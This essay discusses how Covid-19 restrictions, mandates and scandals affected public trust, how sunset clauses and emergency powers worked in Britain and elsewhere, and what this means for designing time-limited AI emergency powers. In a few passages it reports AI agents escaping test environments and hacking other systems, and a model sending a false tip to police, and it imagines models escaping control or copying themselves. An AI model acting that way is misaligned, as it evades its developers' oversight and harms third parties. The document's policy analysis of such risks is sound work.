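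It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections in the first ten months, when the association was already present but there were no vaccines. Bollyky and colleagues looked at phone data and reported a link between reduced movement and lower corruption, but none with trust, so their findings don't support the obvious explanation that trusting people stayed at home more.

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, reduced the problem of reverse causation by using trust measured before the pandemic, in a smaller group of mostly rich countries. Trust in government and in other people was still associated with fewer deaths, although existing social trust mattered less as the pandemic went on. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports a similar pattern, using surveys from 2002 to 2018, but suggests that income inequality may be part of the explanation. A study of 107 countries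 that Casey reviews found more deaths where people trusted each other more, perhaps because people take fewer precautions around those they trust. Trust probably helped, but the 40 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a government could gain by trying to build it.

### Mandates and long restrictions

Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry drew on focus groups and a survey of over 2,000 people. Its consultation indicated that compulsory measures, especially vaccination, had done the most damage to trust. One respondent asked how it was fair when the only options were to "get vaxxed or lose your job". These responses are direct evidence of what people believe happened to them, but someone explaining in 2024 why they lost trust in 2021 may give a reason they settled on later.

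Very little research exists that could check these accounts. *COVID-19 vaccine mandates and their relationship with vaccination intention* (2024), a Canadian evidence review covering five English-speaking countries, found 30 relevant studies, but only two examined trust. Those two suggested that people who trust the government are more likely to support mandates, and that mandates may reduce trust among people who think them unnecessary. Compulsion can provoke opposition. In German surveys of 2,018 people, 3.3 per cent consistently opposed vaccination if it was voluntary and 16.5 per cent if it was compulsory, according to Drug Topics' *Trust As Important as Mandates in Changing Minds About Vaccines* (2022). But the surveys measured how people would feel about a rule, not how much they trusted the government after living under one.

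New Zealand's experience suggests that averages can hide harm to a minority. Tony Blakely, who led the first phase of the royal commission, told the NZ Herald that most people had supported the mandates but that a "substantial minority" had suffered huge pain. The second phase found that by July 2024 almost 25 per cent of education workers who had declined vaccination were out of work, compared with 11 per cent of those who got vaccinated early, according to The Spinoff. The two groups probably differed in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap. Jacinda Ardern told the commissioners that her government had assumed people would return to their jobs once the mandate ended. Nobody checked whether they did, or counted how many employers had imposed their own mandates.

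The commissioners still concluded that mandates were a valid tool, to be used "with great care". People frequently told them that the division over mandates "lingers to this day", according to RNZ's *Lessons from the Covid-19 response inquiry*. Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccine researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, thinks the division has spread to childhood vaccines that have nothing to do with Covid. Gavi's *We can’t entirely blame COVID vaccine mandates for lower vaccination rates today* argues that countries which largely avoided mandates have the same problem. This is a strong argument against mandates being the main cause, but they could still have done harm where governments used them.

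The American figures support the same conclusion. Republicans' confidence in scientists had fallen by 8 points by November 2020, before any vaccine was available. It fell another 14 points over the following year, when vaccine mandates may have contributed.

Long restrictions affected trust differently from newly announced ones. Zoch and Wamsler cite Dutch and Danish studies in which announcing a lockdown raised trust, so strictness alone did not reduce it. Australians became less accepting of restrictions in the second year, when outbreaks were short and infection rates low. The panel for Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry noted that restrictions may cause more distrust the better they work and the longer they last, presumably because people who see little disease see little reason for the rules.

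Zoch and Wamsler attribute the second-year fall in trust to stricter policies, but their German data are less decisive than the study's summary implies. In their simplest model, trust was 0.09 points below its pre-pandemic level, and the gap shrank to 0.04 once they accounted for infections, restrictions and personal circumstances. But no single restriction had a statistically significant effect in that year, and the uncertainty around the gap grew about fivefold as they added factors. Restrictions may explain some of the fall, but these data can't show how much.

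### Rule-breaking, party loyalty and misinformation

In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had driven from London to Durham with his family during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London were already surveying about 40,000 people, and in *The Lancet* they compared England with Scotland and Wales. Confidence in the government fell in England within days of the news, but not comparably in Scotland and Wales, where people were rating their own devolved governments. The participants were volunteers, and England's looser and more confusing rules had already reduced confidence that month. The comparison is still unusually good evidence about a cause of lost trust, because the three countries had much the same epidemic.

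Cummings kept his job, whereas Scotland's chief medical officer, Catherine Calderwood, had resigned in April after visiting her second home. In 2022 the police fined Johnson for attending a gathering in Downing Street during the restrictions. Breaches like these reduced trust without protecting anyone from the virus, whereas a long lockdown that reduces trust also provides some protection.

Party loyalty can change trust even faster. In the year from spring 2025, with no lockdown or new mandate, Democrats' trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 92 to 34 per cent, while Republicans' rose from 63 to 67, according to de Beaumont. Democrats may have been reacting to what the agency's new leaders under President Trump did, as well as to their party, since 60 per cent of all respondents thought federal health agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. But Republicans'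 trust rose slightly after the same decisions, which suggests that party loyalty played a part.

The effect of misinformation is harder to separate from other causes. Siouxsie Wiles, a microbiologist who advised the public during New Zealand's pandemic, cites a Microsoft report that Russian propaganda gained an unusually large audience there from December 2021. Two months later, several thousand people occupied the grounds of parliament. But the government had extended vaccine requirements to much of the workforce that summer, so the timing fits both explanations. Mandates and misinformation may also have reinforced each other, since someone who has just lost a job under a mandate is an easy audience for claims that the vaccine is dangerous. The first phase of the royal commission blamed the two together for "social fissures", the Shepparton News reported.

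### Failure to protect people

Others argue that governments lost trust by letting people die. Casey describes a cross-country study in which governments of countries with more Covid deaths were less trusted on Covid policy. In Germany's first pandemic winter, people in districts with above-average infection rates reported slightly lower trust, which Zoch and Wamsler interpret as a response to a local situation that seemed badly managed. Success can also raise trust. Nakayama (2025) used a natural experiment to show that getting vaccinated raised people's trust in the local governments that ran the programme, but not in the central government.

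Deaths cannot fully explain the loss of trust, because trust also fell in Australia and New Zealand, which had some of the lowest death rates among comparable countries. The Australian evidence does not support only the critics of strict rules, since the panel listed poor access to vaccines among the common causes of distrust, alongside harsh restrictions and secrecy about the evidence for them. A person stuck in lockdown because the government had ordered vaccines too slowly could reasonably complain about both the lockdown and the delay.

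The two accounts probably describe different people and different stages of the pandemic. Strict early rules seem to have gained trust because people saw them as protection. Later rules lost the trust of people who no longer thought the danger justified them. Others, including people with serious health conditions, told New Zealand's commissioners that some protections had been inadequate. A government that relaxed its rules to please the first group would have lost the trust of some people in the second.

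*Review of Covid response finds Australians unlikely to accept lockdowns again* (Crowley, 2024) reports that the Australian panel expects people to tolerate only "short, sharp lockdowns, if any at all" in future. That forecast should be treated with caution, because Australian planners before 2020 left such restrictions out of their plans in the belief that the public would never comply, and the public largely did. People who reject another lockdown in a survey might accept one if a disease were killing children. But they might accept it only after seeing the deaths, when much of the benefit of acting early would be gone.

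### Who has to believe warnings about AI

Trust might have reduced infections mainly by leading millions of people to comply with the rules. Most AI policy has no close equivalent, since a limit on training AI models binds only a few companies. But it still depends on voters accepting slower or more expensive products, legislators funding inspectors, and company staff reporting problems. A single engineer who stops believing that reports lead to anything could leave a regulator unaware of a dangerous model, whereas one person ignoring a lockdown made little difference to an epidemic.

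Trust in those who develop and regulate AI is already low in the United States. In a Pew survey in August 2024, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The figures for AI experts were only somewhat lower, at 55 and 53 per cent. Trust varies widely between countries. When Pew asked in 2025 whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 89 per cent did in India, 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece.

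Distrust of companies may help regulators. In The Manila Times in July 2026, Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, argues that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter rules, as it did for banks after 2008. She cites Pew figures showing that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. But the worries she lists are mostly about jobs, surveillance, crime and the power of big companies. Someone with those worries can want AI regulated and still dismiss a warning that a particular model might escape control, especially if the warning comes from the company that built it. Polls showing support for regulation may therefore overstate support for an expensive emergency measure.

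The CDC's recent history is a bigger worry for anyone designing an AI regulator, because if half the country's trust in an agency depends on who is president, a warning about AI may persuade only the president's supporters. Trust in American state and local health departments fell much less than trust in the CDC. Americans also have more confidence in the health agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026). On whether to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B, nearly four times as many preferred the advice of a paediatricians' association as preferred the CDC's. An AI regulator could have its permanent technical staff publish test results under their own names, and ask an outside professional body to check the most serious results before an emergency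 makes that impossible.

### False alarms and undisclosed incidents

An AI regulator that acts on early evidence will sometimes be wrong. Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because they are so common. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher rate of recent false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Residents had presumably learned to ignore the sirens. AI warnings will be much rarer, so people will have less chance to learn how reliable they are, and each mistake may affect their trust more.

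Hiding an incident should do more damage than a false alarm, because careful organisations also raise false alarms but seldom hide things. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an AI regulator is careful, and then learns something new about it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(careful | news) = 0.7 × P(news | careful) / [0.7 × P(news | careful) + 0.3 × P(news | careless)]

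| News | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Voter's new belief that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious warning proves false | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| A second one proves false | 50% | 90% | 42% |
| Instead, the regulator turns out to have hidden an incident | 2% | 40% | 10% |

The inputs are invented, but the order holds as long as concealment is much rarer among careful regulators than among careless ones. The same reasoning applies to companies. In 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator revealed that the Tokyo Electric Power Company had falsified safety records for years, and by the following April all 17 of the company's reactors were offline for inspections and repairs. Anthropic itself disclosed that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which should have done less harm than a leak, though the two-month delay reduced the advantage.

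A regulator can also limit the damage from false alarms by giving a probability when it issues a warning. Suppose it says there is a one in ten chance that a model can escape its controls, and orders a two-week halt for tests. The tests will probably find nothing, but that would not discredit the warning, as it would if an official had simply announced that the model was dangerous. Over time, people could check whether about one in ten such warnings had proved right.

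## Emergency powers, legitimacy and sunset clauses

Political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, whether or not they like its decisions. This is distinct from trust, since people may obey a minister they distrust because they accept that the decision is the minister's to make. A government that closes businesses or halts an AI company's work needs legitimacy because the people who lose out will have little other reason to comply.

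### What makes an emergency decision legitimate

An emergency order can gain legitimacy from legal authority, a fair process and good results. It has legal authority if an existing law gives the issuing body the power to make it and a court can check this. The process is fair if elected representatives hear the reasons for the order, opponents can respond to those reasons, and someone corrects mistakes. The results are good if the order achieves what its makers promised, with burdens people can accept.

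In December 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to England's first lockdown by the businessman Simon Dolan, holding that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 allowed ministers to make people stay at home. The process was much weaker than the legal authority, because MPs did not vote on the order until it had been in force for 39 days. Researchers still disagree about the lockdown's results.

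When a government must decide under deep uncertainty, nobody can judge the decision by its results yet, so authority and process matter more. There is some evidence that process affects behaviour. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, reports on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and their view depended heavily on whether they thought officials treated people fairly. The study covered everyday law in one city, so it is only indirect evidence about behaviour in emergencies.

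### Cabinets and Parliament on the sidelines

Hallett criticises the British and Scottish governments for sidelining their cabinets. Small groups around Boris Johnson and Nicola Sturgeon settled major questions, often leaving other ministers little to decide. She recommends that pandemic plans guarantee the UK Cabinet a role. In its March 2026 reply, the UK government pointed to its crisis manual, which now recommends two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. But the prime minister at the time will choose the actual structure, so the Cabinet could be sidelined again.

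Parliament also lost influence, partly because ministers at COBR decided on 2 March 2020 not to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act lets ministers make sweeping rules if there is an emergency, existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. Parliament can amend the rules, which lapse after seven days unless it approves them and after 30 days unless ministers make them again. COBR decided against using the Act because there was "still time to legislate". Officials argued that an ordinary bill would let Parliament examine the powers beforehand, and warned Johnson that using the Act would "signal lack of grip".

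The Coronavirus Bill passed both Houses in three sitting days. MPs began debating it on 23 March, the day Johnson announced the lockdown, but the bill contained no specific power to order one. Ministers imposed the lockdown through regulations, which are rules they make using powers in an existing Act, in this case the 1984 Act. Ministers can put regulations before Parliament in three ways.

| Procedure | When the rules take effect | What Parliament can do |
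|---|---|---|
| Draft affirmative | After Parliament approves them | Refuse them in advance |
| Made affirmative | At once | End them by withholding approval for 28 days |
| Made negative | At once | Reject them within 40 days |

The 28-day period pauses during parliamentary recesses, which allowed the first lockdown to run for 39 days without a vote. According to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022), ministers used the made affirmative or made negative procedure for 398 of the 425 Covid regulations up to spring 2021, so Parliament approved only about 6 per cent in advance.

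Some of the rules were plainly urgent, but others could have waited for a vote. The government advised people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020, then used the urgent procedure five weeks later, on 15 June, to make them compulsory on public transport. Scottish ministers used their version of the procedure once or twice a year before the pandemic, then more than 120 times in two years. They used it to introduce vaccine certificates in September 2021 without a prior vote on the regulations, although politicians had been arguing about the scheme in August.

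Haste also made the law worse. Ministers amended one set of travel regulations 57 times, and prosecutors charged some people under versions that no longer applied. Police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it took effect. *Coronavirus Act—Two Years On* (2022), a transcript of expert evidence to MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, records Ronan Cormacain describing regulations that ministers signed at 1 a.m. and brought into force at 4 a.m. Cormacain, who had drafted many of Northern Ireland's Covid rules, said, "I do not know how anybody else could possibly understand them." He thought officials had got into the habit of using urgent procedures and found it hard to stop.

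Britain still did better than most countries at giving parliament a vote on individual Covid regulations. Jeff King, a law professor at University College London, told the same hearing that 23 of the 38 countries and territories he had surveyed, including Germany, France and Sweden, gave parliament no such vote.

### The Coronavirus Act as a test

The Coronavirus Act had the safeguards that parliamentary committees usually ask for in rushed laws. A sunset clause set most of its main provisions to expire after two years. MPs would vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions, and ministers would report on them every two months and could switch off individual powers early.

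Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, said others had described a "devil's bargain" in which MPs gave up scrutiny of the Coronavirus Bill in exchange for later reviews. The government later admitted that Parliament might not have approved the law in the same form without the sunset clause, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. A sunset clause can therefore increase the power ministers get in the first place. Consistent with this, the economists Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass in the US Congress of 2007–08.

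The reviews turned out to be weak. MPs had a single motion covering all the temporary provisions, usually after a 90-minute debate, and could not amend it. The committee called the votes "take it or leave it" because an MP who objected to one power could only vote to end all of them. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the benefits of each power minus its harms, the two ways of voting follow different rules:

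one vote: keep everything if *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ > 0

separate votes: keep power *i* only if *v*ᵢ > 0

If sick-pay support is worth 100 and a bad detention power is worth −5, the package is worth 95 and the detention power survives.

The Coronavirus Act included a power to detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong. MPs still renewed the Act with the detention power in it, by 330 votes to 24 that September and by 484 to 76 the following March. The government gave up the power at the third review, in October 2021, when the motion passed without a formal vote. Separate votes on each power would have made it easier to remove this one earlier, but 40 debates of 90 minutes would take 60 hours, so Parliament would have had to group the powers by subject.

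MPs also relied on ministers' own reports. Fox said the reports gave a fairly positive picture and left out the prosecutors' criticisms, and that no committee was responsible for examining them in time for the votes. CVRO (2021), a University of Birmingham project that tracked Covid law, describes a serious error in one of these reports. On 22 March 2021 the government reported that a power to keep fingerprints and DNA for longer was ending. MPs welcomed the news three days later as they renewed the Act. On 19 April, during a recess, the government posted a correction saying that one of the two regulations under that power would stay in force.

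The biggest gap in the sunset clause was that it didn't cover the powers used for lockdowns. By January 2022 Fox's organisation had counted 565 Covid regulations and similar instruments, of which ministers had made only 27 under the Coronavirus Act. Three of those only ended other powers, and most of the rest dealt with tenancies, sick pay and local government. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under the 1984 Act, which had no expiry date, so MPs could not have ended a lockdown by voting down the Coronavirus Act. Individual lockdown regulations did have end dates or reviews, but ministers could replace them with new ones under the same power.

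The Act ended more or less on time. Ministers had ended about half its temporary powers by late 2021, and most of the others expired in March 2022. They extended a few, mainly those allowing remote court hearings, which Parliament then made permanent. The sunset clause may have contributed, but by then most people were vaccinated and the government wanted to end restrictions anyway.

### Whether sunsets end laws

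Other temporary laws have lasted much longer. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about two days in November 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act at first needed renewal every six months, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, until a permanent terrorism law took effect.

The United States has a similar record. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 permanent. One of the other two let the government demand business records, and officials had secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 the approaching expiry date helped reformers in Congress end that programme, and both powers lapsed in 2020. The sunset clause eventually worked, mostly because a leak had shown legislators how officials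 were using the power.

Emergency powers are easiest to renew when one person can do it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have extended it every year for more than four decades.

Sunset reviews also take a lot of work. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 US states passed laws that would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney found that by 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended the process, often because reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies.

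Nobody seems to have followed a representative sample of emergency powers to see how many ended on schedule. The famous cases probably exaggerate how often legislators renew powers out of habit, because a law that expires attracts little attention. Still, it is fairly clear that the Covid powers ended when the danger faded, and that the terrorism powers lasted because the danger persisted or because politicians feared being blamed for the next attack.

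### Better designs

King told MPs that other countries had used much shorter periods. France initially needed an act of parliament every month to renew its state of emergency, and Norway's fast-tracked Covid law expired after two months. New Zealand's law also had a two-year limit, but its parliament voted every 90 days on whether to continue it.

Legislators can combine several designs, since each has a different weakness.

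| Design | What ends or limits the power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | A date in the law | Legislators may accept a broader power because it is temporary |
| Renewal power by power | A separate vote on each power | Takes a lot of legislators' time |
| Expiry tied to a declaration | Urgent powers stop when the declared emergency ends | The government may keep extending the declaration |
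| Duty to report | Legislators learn how ministers used the power | Ministers write the reports |

The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers, led by a retired appeal judge, proposed in May 2024 that ministers be allowed to use the urgent procedure, which lets them make rules without Parliament's prior approval, only while a declaration of an "urgent health situation" was in force. A minister would have to consult the chief medical officer before making the declaration, and Parliament would have to vote on it beforehand or, if there was no time, within 14 days. The declaration would last two months unless Parliament debated and renewed it. Rules made under the urgent procedure would also expire after two months, while rules that Parliament had approved in advance could last six.

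This proposal would fix much of what went wrong in 2020. The commission would recall Parliament, by video if necessary, if a recess would delay approval of urgent rules beyond 21 days. Under this rule, MPs would have voted on the first English lockdown by mid-April instead of 4 May. During a declared emergency, ministers could still use the urgent procedure for a mask rule they had been considering for weeks, but the minister would have to explain in writing why it could not wait.

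Some lawyers, including a former Supreme Court judge, argued that the government should have used the Civil Contingencies Act. *Public health emergency powers and the rule of law* (Beatson and Lines, 2024) reports that the commission rejected that Act as a tool for most health emergencies. King had warned MPs that with 20 sets of rules in force, monthly renewal would take 240 votes a year, which he feared would become "scrutiny theatre". Renewal every two months would take 120 votes. Fox replied that the burden might have forced ministers to make fewer rules and think about them for longer, though she admitted that nobody can know.

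Module 2's Recommendation 15 adopts much of the commission's plan. Hallett wants Parliament normally to approve substantial emergency powers in advance. Urgent rules would typically expire within two months, and ministers would report every two months on how they had used their powers. The reports would give evidence that the powers were still necessary and describe their effects on human rights. The agreement between these sources counts for less because King and Fox both sat on the commission and Hallett cites its work for the two-month period. Two months is a sensible compromise between speed and scrutiny, but no study has shown that it works better than one month or three.

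The UK government agreed in March 2026 that sunset clauses and duties to report "can be useful mechanisms". It did not promise to use them, and because emergencies differ, it left the choice of procedure to "the governments at that time". Differences between emergencies justify some flexibility about powers, but they are a poor reason to leave safeguards undecided, because a government choosing its own safeguards during an emergency benefits from making them weak. The government did promise to review the Civil Contingencies Act, including its use in pandemics, by March 2027.

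New Zealand's second-phase commissioners argued that new measures are more likely to succeed if governments introduce them in normal times. They also recommended limiting the use of urgency in lawmaking, the Science Media Centre reported. According to the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, future pandemic laws could give governments clearer powers and more flexibility while protecting fundamental rights better. These aims are compatible if the law lets ministers act quickly but defines what they may do and for how long.

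Britain had a chance to scrutinise its emergency legislation before Covid-19. After a 2016 pandemic exercise, officials drafted a Pandemic Flu Bill that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act. But the government never published the draft, and Parliament never examined it, according to the Law Gazette. All three experts at a 2022 hearing thought Parliament should see such drafts before an emergency.

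### Europe's AI powers and Amodei's proposal

The European Union already has standing powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

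The United States has no equivalent federal law, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed one in stages. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's framework with one OpenAI published eight days earlier. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, while the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a release.

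In November Amodei went further, proposing that government be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He presented the plan as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

| | EU AI Act | Amodei's November proposal |
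|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Principles for a law that Congress has not passed |
| Reach | Models on the European market | Frontier developers' training and internal use of models |
| Strongest power | Taking a model off the market | Blocking a training run |
| Time limit | None on the powers, but the law requires regular reviews | A wait of 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model |

The EU's powers have the better claim to legitimacy so far. Europe's legislators debated the AI Act for about three years, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. It is still unknown how well these powers will work. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that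 the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission will have only weak powers over some of the most dangerous work, despite its strong powers over finished products.

Amodei's plan would cover that work, but it would also require officials to make harder judgements. They can test a finished model, but to block a training run they would have to predict what the model will be able to do from earlier models and the developer's plans, both of which the developer knows more about than the government does. Since Amodei runs one of the companies affected, and critics already call his plan regulatory capture, an official who blocked a rival's training run would need to publish unusually good reasons.

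The wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the sunsets that Hallett and the commission recommend, but while each wait would end automatically, the government would keep the power to impose another. The Coronavirus Act did roughly the opposite. It put an expiry date on a set of powers, but the restrictions people cared about were made under another law.

### Expiry dates already in AI law

A few AI laws already have expiry or review dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, was due to expire in May 2025. That year legislators postponed the date to July 2027 and narrowed some of the disclosure rules. A sunset clause should prompt this kind of revision, but the act is also another temporary law that was extended past its first deadline.

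California's 2025 law on frontier AI has no general expiry date, but a state department must recommend updates to its main definitions every year from 2027. The EU's AI Act also provides for regular evaluations. It lets the Commission amend certain technical parts of the law for five years at a time. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, this one renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

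Time-limited measures can also restrict regulators. In 2025 a draft bill in the US Senate would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei objected that ten years was too long for such a fast-moving technology, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now argues that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

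### A time-limited power for AI emergencies

A government may still need to act faster than its permanent AI rules allow, for instance if a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers. An emergency clause based on the pandemic record might look like this:

1. A minister may declare an AI emergency if the government's AI testing body advises in writing that a named model or training run may cause mass casualties or escape its developer's control, and that ordinary powers would be too slow. The minister must publish the advice, except for details that would help an attacker.
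2. During the emergency, the minister may order a named company to pause a training run, cut off access to a model or preserve records. Each order must explain how hospitals and other essential users will keep working.
3. Each order takes effect at once and lapses after 14 days unless the legislature approves it in a separate vote. A company may appeal to a court, which must hear the case within a week.
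4. The declaration and every order under it expire after two months. The legislature may renew each of them twice, for five months at a time. After that, only an ordinary law can continue the restriction.
5. The minister must report every month to a named committee, and the testing body must send the committee its own comments.
6. The minister may not use an older emergency law to impose the same restrictions.

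The last provision addresses the gap in the Coronavirus Act. American presidents could stretch old laws to cover AI. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, to make developers report on their largest training runs. If a president could halt a training run under a law like that, a sunset clause in a new AI law would not end that power. Britain faces the opposite risk. If, as COBR accepted in 2020, ministers cannot use the Civil Contingencies Act for emergencies they saw coming, it may be unavailable for an AI disaster that experts had predicted for years.

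Naming the company and the model keeps the power narrow, but the power would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Legislators would also have to judge technical evidence that they could not fully publish. King suggested giving opposition members access to expert briefings before emergency votes, and the committee in this clause could have the same access.

The strongest objection is that an expiry date suits a passing danger like a pandemic, while the danger from AI may keep growing. A company ordered to halt an AI project could lobby against renewal and resume work the day the order expires, with better chips and more capable models.

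Frequent renewals also create a risk that a necessary order lapses by accident. Suppose that a needed renewal passes 95 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise because of lobbying or an unrelated political fight. An order that expires every two months needs five renewals to last a year:

chance of lasting a year = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

With the two longer renewals in the clause above, the chance is 0.95², or about 90 per cent. A short first period followed by longer ones also makes sense because the government has the least evidence when it first acts.

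Even 90 per cent is too low for a danger that could kill millions, so a temporary power should not be the main protection against a growing danger. The permanent rules should come from an ordinary law like the EU's, and the emergency power should last only long enough for legislators to pass or repair that law. King favoured a one-year limit for the Coronavirus Act because a year is enough time to prepare a proper bill and examine it in the usual way.

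Parliament put off writing a permanent terrorism law for a quarter of a century. A government that expects the danger from AI to last could publish a draft of a permanent law now, while companies and their critics still have time to find its mistakes.

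## Rules that change as evidence arrives

An adaptive policy ties changes in the rules to evidence, whereas a sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date, whatever officials have learned in the meantime. Policymakers agree in advance what they will monitor and which triggers, meaning measured values or events, will start, tighten, loosen or end a measure. When this works, ministers don't have to invent a new policy each time the facts change.

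### Designing an adaptive policy

The approach comes from research on decision-making under deep uncertainty. Hadjisotiriou, Marchau and colleagues (2023), in *Decision making under deep uncertainty for pandemic policy planning*, applied it to Covid-19. They think most Western governments changed their rules daily or weekly in reaction to events, with little strategy behind the changes. They want governments to "prepare, monitor, and adapt" instead, and illustrate this with a method called dynamic adaptive planning. For a city trying to protect its hospitals, the five steps might look like this:

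1. Set the objective. The city wants to keep Covid admissions below 100 a day, the most its hospitals can handle, while closing as little as possible.
2. Choose a first policy and state what it needs to succeed. The city limits gatherings to 50 people, which will work only if people comply and the virus spreads no faster than it does now.
3. Work out how the policy could fail, and prevent some of the failures at once. If people may go to work ill because they need the money, the city introduces sick pay.
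4. Choose what to monitor, known as signposts, and the values that count as triggers. The city tracks average daily admissions over the past week and sets a trigger at 35.
5. Decide what happens at each trigger. Bars close at 35 and reopen once the average has stayed below 20 for two weeks.

The lower threshold for reopening stops the rules from switching back and forth when admissions hover around 35. Triggers can adjust a policy only while its purpose stays the same, so New Zealand needed a new policy when it could no longer eliminate the virus.

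Hadjisotiriou and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no hard evidence" yet that these methods work for pandemics. Their main example is South Korea, which monitored the epidemic closely and had contingency plans ready. By March 2023 it had recorded 665 Covid deaths per million people, compared with 3,437 in the United States, although both countries found their first cases on the same day. But South Korea had been through a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015 and has far less obesity, a risk factor for dying from Covid, so adaptive planning probably explains only part of the fivefold gap.

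### Testing a policy against many futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) introduces policymakers to robust decision making. In this method, analysts start with a policy and look for futures in which it fails, whereas they usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best policy. A computer runs the policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the analysts look for what the failures have in common. They might find that a plan to reopen schools fails only if a new variant spreads at least 50 per cent faster and fewer than 60 per cent of adults are vaccinated. Ministers could then monitor those two conditions without first agreeing on how likely they are.

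Another method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, plans whole sequences of decisions. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure will stop being good enough and identify the measures that could replace it. They draw the result like a metro map, which makes it easier to see whether an early choice rules out a later one. Britain's plan for flood defences on the Thames Estuary works this way. The Environment Agency tracks sea level and other indicators, and after a ten-year review it brought the deadline for raising some defences forward from 2065 to 2050. Flood planners have years to act on these readings, but pandemic planners had days or weeks.

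### Choosing by regret

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can compare policies by their regret, which is the gap between a policy's result and the best result possible in the same world:

regret = harm under this policy − lowest harm under any policy in that world

The invented figures below give the total harm from a virus and the restrictions against it, in billions of pounds, with regret in brackets. Expected harm assumes a 60 per cent chance of a mild virus, 30 per cent of a moderate one and 10 per cent of a severe one.

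| Policy | Mild virus | Moderate virus | Severe virus | Worst regret | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 2 (0) | 20 (0) | 100 (60) | 60 | 17.2 |
| Strict start, then triggers | 12 (10) | 22 (2) | 50 (10) | 10 | 18.8 |
| Long lockdown | 40 (38) | 40 (20) | 40 (0) | 38 | 40.0 |

Advice alone has the lowest expected harm, but the strict start has by far the smallest worst regret. The strict start isn't the best policy in any of the three worlds, but it is never far from the best. The expected values also depend on the chance of a severe virus, which nobody knows. If that chance is above about 13 per cent, and a mild virus remains twice as likely as a moderate one, the strict start also has lower expected harm than advice alone. Two ministers who put the chance at 10 and 15 per cent would therefore disagree about which policy has the lower expected harm, but agree about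 which has the smallest worst regret.

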